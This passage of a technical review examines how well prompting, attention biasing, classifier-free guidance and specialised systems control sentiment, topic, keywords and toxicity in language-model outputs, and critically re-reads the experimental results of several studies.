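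The examples worked largely through their style. With the three questions removed and only the answers left, Mistral 7B scored 6.94, almost the same as the 6.99 it scored with the full examples. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from unrelated kinds of question, the score fell to 4.13. By contrast, random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' classification experiments. In open-ended writing, the model evidently copies more than an example's layout, so a poorly chosen example can produce worse results than no example.

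Zhao and colleagues found that the base model Mistral 7B scored 6.52 with no examples in the prompt when they always chose the likeliest token and penalized repetition. The base model did worse with more random sampling, while the instruction-tuned version did about equally well with all the settings. Some apparent failures of zero-shot prompting may therefore be due to the sampling settings.

### What instruction tuning adds

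Ouyang and colleagues made the best-known comparison between a prompted base model and an instruction-tuned one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by about 40 contractors, had the contractors rank different outputs, and trained a second model to predict the rankings. They then used its predictions as a reward to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 further, and called the result InstructGPT.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models were full size. To give GPT-3 a better chance, two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find a few-shot prompt that would put it into "an instruction-following mode". Contractors still preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the winning prompt. The prompt helped considerably but closed less than half the gap to an even split. InstructGPT also kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum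 of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did.

These preferences cover helpfulness as a whole, so they are only loosely related to attribute control. An appendix has a more closely related test that is also properly zero-shot. Ouyang and colleagues had the models finish 5,000 sentences, such as one about a team suspended for hazing. The prompt asked for a "polite, respectful, and unbiased" completion in one condition and "maximally biased and offensive language" in another. An automatic scorer then rated the completions' toxicity from 0 to 1.

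| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Asking GPT-3 to be respectful had no visible effect. The difference in toxicity between the two opposite instructions was about four times as large for InstructGPT (0.204) as for GPT-3 (0.052). Without an instruction, the two models were equally toxic, so InstructGPT's training had made its output depend more on the instruction, in either direction, without making it more polite in general. In human ratings of a smaller set, InstructGPT was also less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respect.

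This is the clearest evidence here against the strict claim, but its instructions were in a form that suits a tuned model. A descriptive prompt, such as one presenting the sentence as part of a courteous letter, might have had more effect on GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also made the task harder by deliberately including many toxic openings, which the models tended to continue in the same tone. The fourteen conversations of Askell and colleagues did reduce toxicity in base models, even after toxic openings. The two results are not strictly comparable because the models and scorers differ, but a long demonstration probably gives a base model much stronger evidence about tone than a single line does.

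The benefit of instruction tuning also depends on the examples used. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from public collections of tasks phrased as instructions, one of them the FLAN collection. Contractors rated these models about the same as plain GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, which took about an hour's work. The public collections consist largely of questions with short, checkable answers, while people using GPT-3 mostly wanted open-ended writing.

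Training a model to follow some kinds of constraints can improve how well it follows others. *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested T0, an 11-billion-parameter model already instruction-tuned on public tasks. When the prompt requested a length within a five-word range, T0's outputs met the request 65% of the time. This rose to 82% after further training on requests about keywords, grammar, content and style, but not length.

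### Newer base models

The base models in most of these experiments are old, and researchers now seldom test new ones for attribute control. One reason is that base models lack a chat template (the fixed layout that separates a user's message from the reply). *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trains both base and instruction-tuned models to meet requirements that a program can check. It therefore reports no scores for the base models before that training. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which builds control into the training of a new model, compares that model with the older base model Pythia 2.8B. Pythia has no official instruction-tuned version, so the researchers fine-tuned it before trying to steer it.

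*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) also notes that comparisons often leave out base models, and finds that base models can do better. On zero-shot school mathematics problems, the tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 did over 30% worse than the base versions. However, the two kinds of model used different sampling methods, and the problems tested mathematical accuracy rather than control of style.

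*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) measures how well models adapt to demonstrations in the prompt, including on tasks such as predicting one person's preferences. Instruction tuning usually made them worse at this, though it improved their scores on ordinary tests of ability. Base models may therefore be easier than tuned models to steer with examples but harder to steer with a plain request. The zero-shot comparison, which uses only plain requests, would be simple to run on a current base model. It would not need a chat template, since Lin and colleagues got answers from base models in 2023 with little more than headings to mark the question and the answer.

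## Can a small model be controlled zero-shot by changing what it attends to?

Hazarika and colleagues credited GPT-3 with zero-shot control and wanted to get the same from BART-base, which is roughly a thousandth of its size. They fine-tuned BART-base for conversation, but not for any attribute they tested, and then changed how the trained model used its input while generating text. In an interview for Amazon Science's *Controlling language generation models without training data*, Mahdi Namazifar said that people generally expected manual changes like these to ruin a model's output.

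BART has an encoder, which turns the input into one vector per token, and a decoder, which generates the output. The decoder uses attention to bring in information from other tokens. Attention gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Cross-attention covers the input tokens, and self-attention covers the tokens the decoder has already generated.

### Shifting attention within the input

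Attention biasing multiplies some of the cross-attention weights by a number that the researchers choose, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

$$\mathcal{N}\left(b \odot \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

The decoder computes $Q$ from its own text so far, and $K$ and $V$ from the encoded input. Comparing $Q$ with $K$ gives a score for each input token, and the softmax turns these scores into weights ($d$ is the dimension of the vectors). The additions to ordinary attention are $b$, which holds a multiplier for each input token, and $\mathcal{N}$, which does the rescaling.

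Suppose the input contains a fact and a conversation, and the decoder gives the fact a total weight of 0.2 and the conversation 0.8. A bias of 5 to 1 in favour of the fact turns these into $0.2 \times 5 = 1.0$ and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. Dividing by their sum, 1.8, gives about 0.56 and 0.44, so the fact now has the larger share. But if the fact had started at 0.01, the same bias would have raised it only to about 0.05.

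Hazarika and colleagues tested this on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations between pairs of online workers. The model received the last five messages and a "knowledge snippet", a sentence with a relevant fact. The aim was to make its replies more informative. Three annotators rated each reply for 200 conversations. For informativeness, a reply scored 1 if it contained no facts, 3 if it borrowed words from the snippet but made up facts, and 5 if it used the snippet directly without making anything up.

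| Bias towards the snippet | Informativeness (1–5) | Fluency (0–1) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 0.796 | 3.76 |
| 5 to 1 throughout | 3.84 | 0.786 | 3.81 |
| Rising gradually from 0 to 5 | 3.80 | 0.788 | 3.83 |

The gradual version was meant to imitate people, who often respond to the last message before adding something new. Both versions made the replies significantly more informative, with no significant change in fluency or relevance. But the annotators agreed only modestly about relevance (0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers picked each snippet for its similarity to the reply a person had actually written, then kept only conversations where the two overlapped more than average.

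A stronger bias made the model copy more from the snippet. On conversations about common subjects, the ROUGE overlap between the replies and the snippet was 0.22 with no bias, 0.28 at 5 to 1 and 0.38 at 50 to 1. At 50 to 1 the model practically ignored the conversation and was noticeably worse at predicting people's actual replies. Hazarika and colleagues therefore used 5 to 1 in their other experiments.

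### Adding an average of sample phrases

More attention to a fact can make a reply more informative, but a conversation may contain nothing that would lead the model to ask a question. For attributes like this, Hazarika and colleagues added something to attend to, a method they call context augmentation. They took 1,000 questions from the training conversations, encoded each one and averaged the results:

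$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{enc}(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a sample question and $n$ is the number of samples. Averaging is supposed to keep what the questions have in common and blur their subjects. The researchers then placed $C$ in front of the encoded conversation. The simplest steering vectors also come from averages, but $C$ is extra input for the decoder to attend to and leaves the other vectors unchanged.

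In some runs they also biased attention 5 to 1 towards $C$, only for the first six tokens of the reply. They ran a similar test for positive sentiment, with sample phrases such as "That's awesome" and "Oh that is great". The sentiment column below gives the average classifier score, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Method | Replies with a question | Relevance of those replies (1–5) | Sentiment score |
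|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 29.1% | 3.70 | 0.561 |
| Context augmentation | 29.3% | 3.62 | 0.551 |
| Context augmentation and attention biasing | 35.2% | 3.56 | 0.619 |

The added context had almost no effect until the researchers biased the model's attention toward it. A larger bias produced even more questions, but the replies became less relevant. Even at a bias of 5 to 1, average relevance was a little lower than with no control, though the difference was not statistically significant.

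The sentiment result looks fragile. In the preprint, *Zero-Shot Controlled Generation with Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür, 2021), the same two methods together raised the score only from 0.570 to 0.572.

The gain of six percentage points in questions is also small, and almost two-thirds of the replies still had no question. The researchers suggest this may be a good thing, since the model may be asking questions only where they fit. But the average of 1,000 varied questions may have been a weak signal. A handful of openings for yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you like" and "Have you ever", had a much larger effect, raising the share of sentences that were yes-or-no questions from 7.5% to 27.2%.

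The method failed with either-or questions, which made up 0.0% of sentences both with and without control. The share of yes-or-no questions nearly doubled instead, to 14.2%. Hazarika and colleagues suggest that either-or questions were too rare in the training conversations for the model to learn them. Their sample phrases probably contributed too, because they included "Is it just" and "Is there a reason", which are more likely to begin a yes-or-no question.

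These experiments are zero-shot only in a loose sense, because the averaged phrases are examples of the attributes, though not worked examples of replies. Hazarika and colleagues also compared their method with no control at all, not with a written request such as "Ask a question". They relied on earlier work for the view that prompting fails in smaller models. But GPT-2, about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, later responded well to written requests for positive and negative film reviews. BART-base is even smaller and might not have responded, but these results don't show whether it would have.

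### A second decoder, and a change that failed

The preprint also describes decoder mixing, which the published version leaves out. Two decoders run side by side, and each layer passes on a weighted average of their outputs. Hazarika and colleagues mixed their dialogue decoder with the original BART decoder, which had learned to reconstruct its input and therefore tended to copy. Combining all three methods raised the share of replies with a question to 41.7%, or 73.7% when they averaged ten sample questions instead of 1,000. But when the knowledge snippet came at the end of the input instead of the beginning, replies used less of the snippet with decoder mixing alone than with no control.

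The team also tried biasing self-attention toward the words the decoder had just generated. The output became ungrammatical, and its perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model, GPT-2, predicted the text) rose from 40 to 143. They suggest that self-attention keeps BART's output fluent while cross-attention connects it to the input, which would explain why they could alter cross-attention so freely.

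That makes the method hard to extend to GPT-style models, which have no separate cross-attention. Their self-attention covers the prompt, the user's message and the model's own output as a single sequence.

### Strengthening a prompt in GPT-style models

One solution is to process the prompt separately from the generated text. *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting* (Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding a second model to GPT-2 Large that reads only the prompt, out of concern that a prompt's influence fades as the output gets longer. At each step, GPT-2 predicts the next token using both the text so far and the second model's reading of the prompt. It also keeps a separate record of the text, which the prompt does not affect, and later steps use only this record of the earlier text. The prompt can therefore have its full influence at every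 step without building up in the model's internal state.

The task was to write texts of 32 tokens containing three to five given words. An ordinary prompt got 72.2% of the words into the text and the new method 98.4%, with similar ratings for common sense. When the text also had to continue a short story, the new method raised the share of words included from 57.0% to 96.9% but lowered the common-sense rating from 81.2 to 69.3. GPT-2's weights stayed frozen, but the second model had been trained to get given words into sentences, so this isn't zero-shot control.

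*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) changes self-attention directly, without training. Its method, PASTA, multiplies the attention weights on everything outside a highlighted passage, such as an instruction, by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. This is the same operation as Hazarika and colleagues' attention biasing, but with a ratio of 100 to 1. In the earlier example, it would raise a weight of 0.2 to about 0.96. PASTA does this in only some of the model's attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights). Applying it to all of them gave worse results than an ordinary prompt.

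Zhang and colleagues chose the heads by trying each one on 1,000 labelled examples from each of several tasks. They then tested two older models, LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, on short biographies. One instruction was to replace "she" and "he" with "they", and another was to give the person's occupation in JSON, a data format that programs can read. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Pronouns changed | Valid JSON | Valid JSON with the right occupation |
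|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, prompt only | 71.8 | 60.0 | 54.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, heads chosen on other tasks | 83.7 | 88.2 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, heads chosen partly on this task | 96.4 | 96.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-J, prompt only | 39.9 | 28.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-J, heads chosen on other tasks | 91.6 | 46.7 | 34.7 |
| GPT-J, heads chosen partly on this task | 93.0 | 91.5 | 18.6 |

The rows with heads chosen on other tasks are the fairest test of zero-shot control, and they show large gains in pronouns and valid JSON. But control also requires the right answer. With these heads, LLaMA-7B produced far more valid JSON but gave the right occupation less often. In the last row, GPT-J nearly always used the right format but usually gave the wrong occupation.

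Emphasizing the instruction in the text did not work as a substitute for changing the model's attention. When Zhang and colleagues put asterisks around the pronoun instruction, LLaMA-7B's success rate fell from 71.8% to 39.1%.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, returned to a weaker bias in every head. Their method, InstaBoost, adds a constant $B$ to the instruction's scores before the softmax. The softmax exponentiates each score, so this multiplies the instruction's weights by $e^B$ before rescaling. This is the same operation as attention biasing, with a bias of 5 to 1 corresponding to $B = \ln 5 \approx 1.6$.

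The experiments used multipliers up to 20 on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and compared InstaBoost with PASTA and SpotLight. SpotLight raises the instruction's share of attention whenever it falls below a set minimum. The table gives the percentage of successful outputs on tasks that asked for an emotion or a persona.

| Method | Emotion | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 16.0 |
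| Instruction only | 69.3 | 86.0 |
| PASTA | 82.3 | 88.5 |
| SpotLight | 92.7 | 79.0 |
| InstaBoost | 88.0 | 92.5 |

Most of the control came from the written instruction, which alone raised the emotion score by 65 points. InstaBoost added another 19. On toxicity tasks, InstaBoost made no real difference (62% against 64% for the instruction alone). The comparison slightly favours the attention methods, because the researchers used validation data to choose the strengths of InstaBoost and SpotLight, while the plain instruction had no strength to tune.

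Too much emphasis on the instruction still reduced relevance, especially with SpotLight. In one example, the instruction was to express sadness and the user asked, "How do you define art?" At a high setting, SpotLight's output described feeling sad and never mentioned art. Guardieiro and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the context provide competing rules. If one relevant rule comes from the instruction and four come from the context, a multiplier of 5 means the context must be about $(5 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 1.8$ times as strong to override the instruction. The multiplier also weakens the influence of context that the model needs for a good answer.

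Methods that edit the attention weights also have a practical drawback, because they need the full table of weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid storing. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by changing the highlighted tokens' key vectors (the rows of $K$) before the model computes any weights. They report better results than earlier methods on standard tests, with much less delay and memory use.

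### Exaggerating the prompt's effect on each token

Classifier-free guidance leaves attention alone and changes the probabilities of the next token. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it from image generation. The model predicts each token twice, with the prompt $c$ and without it, and the method exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \hat{p}(w \mid c) = \log p(w) + \gamma\,\big(\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(w)\big)$$

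Both predictions also depend on the text written so far, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. When $\gamma$ is 1, this is ordinary prompting, and larger values strengthen the prompt, which ordinary prompting has no setting for. The method is a form of decoding-time control in which the language model can replace the classifier, because by Bayes' rule $p(w \mid c)/p(w)$ measures how strongly a token suggests the prompt.

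Suppose a prompt asks for enthusiasm and the reply can begin only with "Wow" or "The". The probability of "Wow" is 0.05 without the prompt and 0.20 with it. At $\gamma = 2$, the weight for "Wow" is $0.20^2/0.05 = 0.80$ and the weight for "The" is $0.80^2/0.95 \approx 0.67$. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "Wow" is 0.54. At $\gamma = 3$, it is 0.85.

Image models need special training before they can make predictions without a prompt, but an ordinary language model can already continue text without one. Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, may also get this training. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) sometimes blanks out the condition during training so that the model learns to predict both with and without it.

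Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on the chatbot GPT4All with 25 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message), such as one asking for a sad response. For the comparison prediction, they used the chatbot's default system prompt, which asked for "an appropriate response", instead of no prompt. With the sad prompt, guidance therefore exaggerated only the difference between "sad" and "appropriate". People then compared replies with and without guidance, without knowing which was which. At a guidance strength of 3, they judged the guided reply better at following the system prompt 75% of the time and better at answering the user 52% of the time, so there was no sign of lost relevance. Relevance fell at strengths of 4 and above.

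This is good evidence that guidance strengthens a prompt, but the study is fairly small, with 611 votes over six strengths, or about a hundred for each if they were evenly spread. The votes also don't measure how many replies were sad, because one reply can be sadder than the other without being very sad.

Guidance roughly doubles the computation, because the model makes two predictions for every token. It also reduces variety, and high guidance strengths lowered accuracy on programming and arithmetic tests.

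High strengths can also promote very unlikely tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million without the prompt and one in ten thousand with it. At $\gamma = 3$, its weight before rescaling is $(10^{-4})^3/(10^{-6})^2 = 1$, which is more than the weight of "The" in the earlier example (about 0.57). The version of guidance in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes any token whose probability under the ordinary prompt is below a threshold, however strongly the token suggests the requested attribute.

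## How well do zero-shot instructions control sentiment, topic and keywords?

Instruction-tuned models made prompting a serious alternative to specialised control methods, but two comparative studies reached opposite conclusions about which works better. Ashok and Póczos concluded that prompting beats decoding-time control on instruction-tuned models, while Lorandi and Belz concluded that specialised systems consistently beat prompted general-purpose models. Both studies used models from 2023 but differed in almost everything else, including who or what judged the results.

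### A prompted model against a human writer

Ashok and Póczos tested models with about 7 billion weights. In most of their tasks, the model had to continue the opening of a text so that the continuation was, for example, positive or exciting. The zero-shot prompts stated the attribute without defining it, and the researchers did not try to improve the wording. Ashok also did the tasks, to provide a human comparison. Each method produced 50 texts per task (20 for topic). Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, rated each text from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency.

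The table gives the attribute ratings for Mistral 7B.

| Attribute | No control | Best decoding-time method | Zero-shot prompt | Prompt with two examples | Ashok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 6.48 | 7.48 | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.92 |
| Positive | 7.26 | 7.63 | 8.11 | 7.69 | 8.04 |
| About world events | 6.79 | 7.21 | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.84 |
| Sensational | 7.08 | 7.18 | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 6.76 | 7.03 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 7.44 |
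| Ironic | 6.92 | – | 7.65 | 7.18 | 7.91 |

The zero-shot prompt beat the decoding-time methods on every attribute where they were compared, though by only 0.02 points on sensationalism. For irony, the researchers abandoned those methods because FUDGE took 14 hours to generate five stories.

Matching Ashok is less impressive than it sounds. Ashok is one person, and raters gave the uncontrolled text 7.26 for positivity, so the best result was less than a point higher. On sensationalism, Ashok scored only 0.16 points more than the model with no instruction, so there was very little control to match. The gap on irony, which Ashok and Póczos call notable, is also uncertain, because it is 0.26 points and the irony ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.61.

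The ratings also leave out relevance. The zero-shot continuation of "And ignorance of them contributes" began "to the overall quality of life", which is positive and fluent but praises ignorance. For the opening "A lot of drivers put a", the model wrote only "Sure, I'd be happy to help." This reply came from the half of the sentiment results with the higher ratings. The survey included a question about whether each text had done the task, but the published tables omit the answers.

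The decoding-time methods may have had a disadvantage too. The researchers trained any classifiers the methods needed on labels from GPT-3.5, and they chose each method's settings by looking at five sample outputs for sentiment. Tuning the methods separately for each attribute might have improved their results.

Ashok and Póczos released their data as part of ConGenBench, a collection of 17 sets of writing tasks, with 18 further datasets for training classifiers of attributes such as formality, urgency and clickbait. Their comparison used only a small part of the collection, so the results cover fewer attributes than the full benchmark.

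### Numbers of words and sentences

The same study tested structural constraints. The table shows the percentage of outputs that met each constraint when Mistral 7B continued openings from web pages. NeuroLogic, the competing method, generates a likely continuation for every candidate token at each step and checks whether that continuation meets the constraint.

| Requirement | Zero-shot prompt | NeuroLogic |
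|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 72 | 5 |
| Exactly 5 words | 12 | 3 |
| Exactly 10 words | 14 | 9 |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 88 | 50 |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 92 | 100 |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 88 | 96 |

The prompt worked well for sentences and for short ranges of words, but badly for exact word counts. Results on the other four sets of openings were similar, with 0% to 34% of outputs containing exactly five words. This may be partly because the published template asks for a number "between" a lower and an upper limit, so a request for exactly five words apparently read "between 5 and 5 words".

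Ashok and Póczos also report that no output contained exactly two verbs, which they call a catastrophic failure, but it looks more like a counting error. Every method scored 0% on "exactly two verbs" and "exactly one noun" for all five sets of openings, while nearly every score for "no pronouns" was 100%. It is hard to believe that three very different methods almost always avoided pronouns but never wrote a text with exactly one noun. A program that usually failed to recognise parts of speech, and so counted none, would produce these scores.

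### Twelve systems on the same data

Researchers usually test a new control system with data and a classifier they chose themselves, so the published scores can't be compared. Lorandi and Belz therefore ran ten specialised systems and two prompted models on the same four sets of openings. A typical zero-shot prompt was a request for "a fluent English text" that started with the given words and had a positive sentiment. They used three classifiers for sentiment and three for topic.

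The table gives the percentage of texts that met each request. A system with no control would match the requested sentiment about half the time and the requested topic about a quarter of the time.

| Request | Llama 2 70B Chat | Falcon 40B Instruct | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 90.7 | 79.8 | 92.6 (Prior CTG) |
| One of four topics | 55.6 | 45.9 | 84.3 (Prior CTG) |
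| All four given keywords | 27.6 | 28.8 | 100 (C BART) |
| Sentiment and topic together | 48.4 | 29.3 | 53.9 (Prior CTG) |

Prior CTG uses learned prefixes for each attribute. C BART starts from the keywords and repeatedly inserts and replaces other words around them, which makes it easy to keep all the keywords.

The keyword task was quite unnatural. A model might have to start from an everyday opening and work in "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield" within 100 tokens. Llama 2 included at least one of the keywords in 89.8% of its texts. C BART had a perfect keyword score, but its writing was worse by SLOR, which measures how probable a text is under a language model, with an allowance for rare words. C BART's SLOR was 9.7, compared with 13.2 for Llama 2. C BART is still the better choice for a user who needs every keyword, but it can't also control sentiment or topic.

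The paper's text describes PPLM as the best system for controlling sentiment and topic together, but its table gives PPLM 51.9% and Prior CTG 53.9%. PPLM's score is also hard to compare with the others because it presumably covers only science and technology, the easiest topic for most systems. According to the appendix and the paper's list of topic settings, PPLM had no option for sports, business or world news.

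Llama 2's low score on the combined request comes mostly from topic errors. When asked for both attributes, it got the sentiment right in 87.6% of texts and the topic right in 55.7%. Both were right in 48.4% of texts, close to the $0.876 \times 0.557 \approx 48.8\%$ expected if the two kinds of error were independent. Asking for a sentiment as well hardly changed Llama 2's topic accuracy, which was 56.0% by the same measure when topic was the only request. Prior CTG's topic accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.9% when sentiment was added.

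### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree only slightly on sentiment. Llama 2 with a zero-shot prompt beat four of the seven specialised systems that control sentiment and lost to Prior CTG, GeDi and DisCup. Ashok and Póczos tested none of those three. A prompt could easily beat FUDGE and NeuroLogic and still lose narrowly to Prior CTG.

DExperts is the only specialised method in both studies, but the second study probably tested it with its control turned off. Lorandi and Belz measured 50.5% control of sentiment, which is chance level, on a dataset where its creators had reported 95.4%. Lorandi and Belz's appendix lists a value of zero for alpha, the setting that determines how strongly DExperts' two small models affect the output. At zero they have no effect and the text comes from GPT-2 alone, which would explain the low score.

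The other re-run scores also differed from the published ones. Five of eight were lower, and the old and new scores were not significantly correlated across all eight. Some of the difference must come from the change of classifiers, but the DExperts result shows that settings can matter just as much.

The choice of judge probably affected the topic results most. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. Prior CTG and GeDi, the two systems with the highest topic scores, were trained on the same collection, and one of the classifiers came from the team that built Prior CTG. Both systems had therefore been trained to produce the kind of text the classifiers were trained to recognise, while Llama 2 was given only the name of the topic.

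Suppose a model is asked for a story with a business topic and writes about two sisters who open a bakery. A person might accept that, but a classifier trained on AG News may assign it another label, because the business articles in that dataset are mostly about companies and markets and the classifier has no "none of these" option. A system trained on AG News would be more likely to write about oil prices and have its story classified as business.

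A system can score very high when it is trained on the same labels as the classifier that scores it. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, trained several systems on AG News and scored them with a classifier trained on the same dataset. The best reached 98.0% on topic using the smallest version of GPT-2, which has several hundred times fewer weights than Llama 2 70B. The small model had learned to write the kind of article that the classifier had learned to sort, so its score is not good evidence that it understands topics better than the larger model.

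The wording of the request made the problem worse. Lorandi and Belz asked for texts with a "World" topic, which is the AG News label but not something people normally say. Ashok and Póczos asked for text about world events and used human judges, who rated Mistral's texts slightly higher than Ashok's. So Llama 2's 55.6% probably underestimates how often readers would accept its texts as on topic. Nobody asked readers to judge those texts, so the size of the underestimate is unknown.

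Sentiment has less of this problem, since "positive" means much the same to a user and to a classifier, but the classifiers still make mistakes. Lorandi and Belz's three sentiment classifiers correctly labelled 90.5%, 95.2% and 85.7% of real Yelp reviews, an average of 90.5%. If they were equally accurate on generated text, a system with perfect control would score about 90.5%. Llama 2 scored 90.7% and Prior CTG 92.6%, both above that supposed maximum, so generated text may be easier to classify than real reviews. With both systems this close to the limit, a gap of two points is little evidence that Prior CTG controls sentiment better.

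GeDi scored 95.0% and 97.6% on sentiment with two of the classifiers, which would make it the best system, but only 81.0% with the third. The third classifier missed more than a quarter of the positive Yelp reviews, and GeDi was weaker on positive text, so the classifier's errors may partly explain the low score. Averaging three classifiers reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't help with topic, because all three were trained on the same articles.

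Specialised systems also tend to do best on text that resembles their training data. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) describes small add-on modules trained for the base model Llama 3 8B. With a module trained on Yelp reviews, the model produced the requested sentiment in 91% of texts on three review datasets, but in only 79% when the openings came from academic phrases and image captions. Without a module, the base model averaged 60% over all the datasets. Its prompt was just a tag with the word "Positive" or "Negative", much like the control codes that gave Ye and colleagues their weakest results, so a descriptive sentence might have done better.

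These results support Ashok and Póczos on ordinary attributes like sentiment. A good instruction-tuned model given a plain request does about as well as a system built for the purpose, and it needs no labelled data. But it needs far more memory. Llama 2 70B took up 138 gigabytes, compared with about 7 for Prior CTG. The specialised system's advantage on required keywords is real, because a program can check whether a word is there without relying on a classifier.

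### Results on newer models

The models in both comparisons are now three years old. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) report the newest zero-shot results on sentiment in *SENSESHIFT*. They took short stories and Yelp reviews, picked one sentence at random from each, and asked the model to replace it with a sentence of a given sentiment, specified as a number from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The table shows how often the new sentence fell into the correct class (negative, neutral or positive).

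| Model | Stories | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompted | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 54% | 49% |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 65% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 66% | 64% |
| SenseShift, trained on the same kind of text | 78% | 69% |
| SenseShift, trained on the other kind of text | 61% | 85% |

The researchers' own system, SenseShift, has only 395 million parameters. It fills in the blanked-out sentence one word at a time, using the text on both sides.

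These percentages are much lower than the 90.7% for Llama 2, but the task is harder because it has three classes instead of two and the sentence has to fit into an existing text. If the requested numbers were spread evenly, a model that always wrote positive sentences would score 40%, so the smallest Gemma showed no real control. Control improved with size, and the two larger models scored well above 40%.

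The scoring again favoured SenseShift, the trained system. Masoudian and colleagues scored every sentence with VADER, which rates text using a word list and simple rules. SenseShift had learned from VADER's scores, while the prompted models were given a number but no examples of scored sentences. VADER would probably rate "He never came home" as neutral because the sentence is sad but has no obviously emotional words. A prompted model that wrote it when asked for a sad sentence would then be marked as failing.

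On stories, gpt-oss-120B beat the version of SenseShift trained only on reviews (66% against 61%). On reviews, it lost to both versions. Oddly, the version trained on stories did better on reviews than the version trained on reviews. The researchers could not afford to test the largest models, and they warn that stronger models might narrow the gap. The test included none of the leading commercial models of 2026, so there is still no good figure for how well a current top model follows a plain request for sentiment or topic. The task also combines the direction of sentiment with its strength, which is harder to request.

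### Why examples often lowered control

In the early work on GPT-3, examples usually improved performance on a task. Both comparative studies found several cases where they made control worse. Lorandi and Belz added two examples to each prompt and got these percentages:

| Request | Llama 2, no examples | Llama 2, two examples | Falcon, no examples | Falcon, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.7 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 65.8 |
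| Topic | 55.6 | 51.1 | 45.9 | 39.0 |
| At least one keyword | 89.8 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 77.1 |
| All four keywords | 27.6 | 17.7 | 28.8 | 27.0 |
| Sentiment and topic | 48.4 | 39.3 | 29.3 | 24.6 |

Bad examples are the most likely reason for the fall in sentiment control. For the two datasets that provided about 70% of the openings, the "positive" example was a sentence about tectonic activity on the Moon, and the "negative" example was a sentence about the size of a sail that a company planned to fly in 2016. Both are neutral, so under the hidden-concept account they are evidence that the word "positive" in the request has no effect on what comes next. A model that learned from them would give less weight to the instruction, and its control would get worse.

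Llama 2's prompt also had a formatting fault. Its chat template puts special markers at the start and end of each user turn, but the published prompt with examples has an opening marker only before the first request, and a closing marker after every request and every example answer. This may be why Llama 2's keyword scores collapsed on two of the four datasets. Falcon's prompt used ordinary speaker labels, and Falcon included at least one keyword more often with examples than without. But Falcon's control of sentiment fell by 14 points with examples, so faulty markers can't be the only reason that examples weakened control.

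Results with examples were also much less stable. The standard deviation of Llama 2's sentiment score rose from 2.9 points to 8.7, and Falcon's rose from 1.9 to 10.2. Only one pair of examples was used for each kind of dataset, so these figures don't establish how examples affect stability in general.

Ashok and Póczos wrote better examples, with mixed results. On sentiment, two examples lowered Mistral's rating from 8.11 to 7.69 but raised MPT's from 7.73 to 8.02 and Falcon's from 7.88 to 7.96. The large fall on irony, from 7.65 to 7.18, was partly a formatting failure. The model often wrote a suitable story, then invented a new writing prompt and answered that too. Cutting the output where the invented prompt began would have solved this, and anyone using the method in practice would do so, but the researchers decided that it would give the method unfair help.

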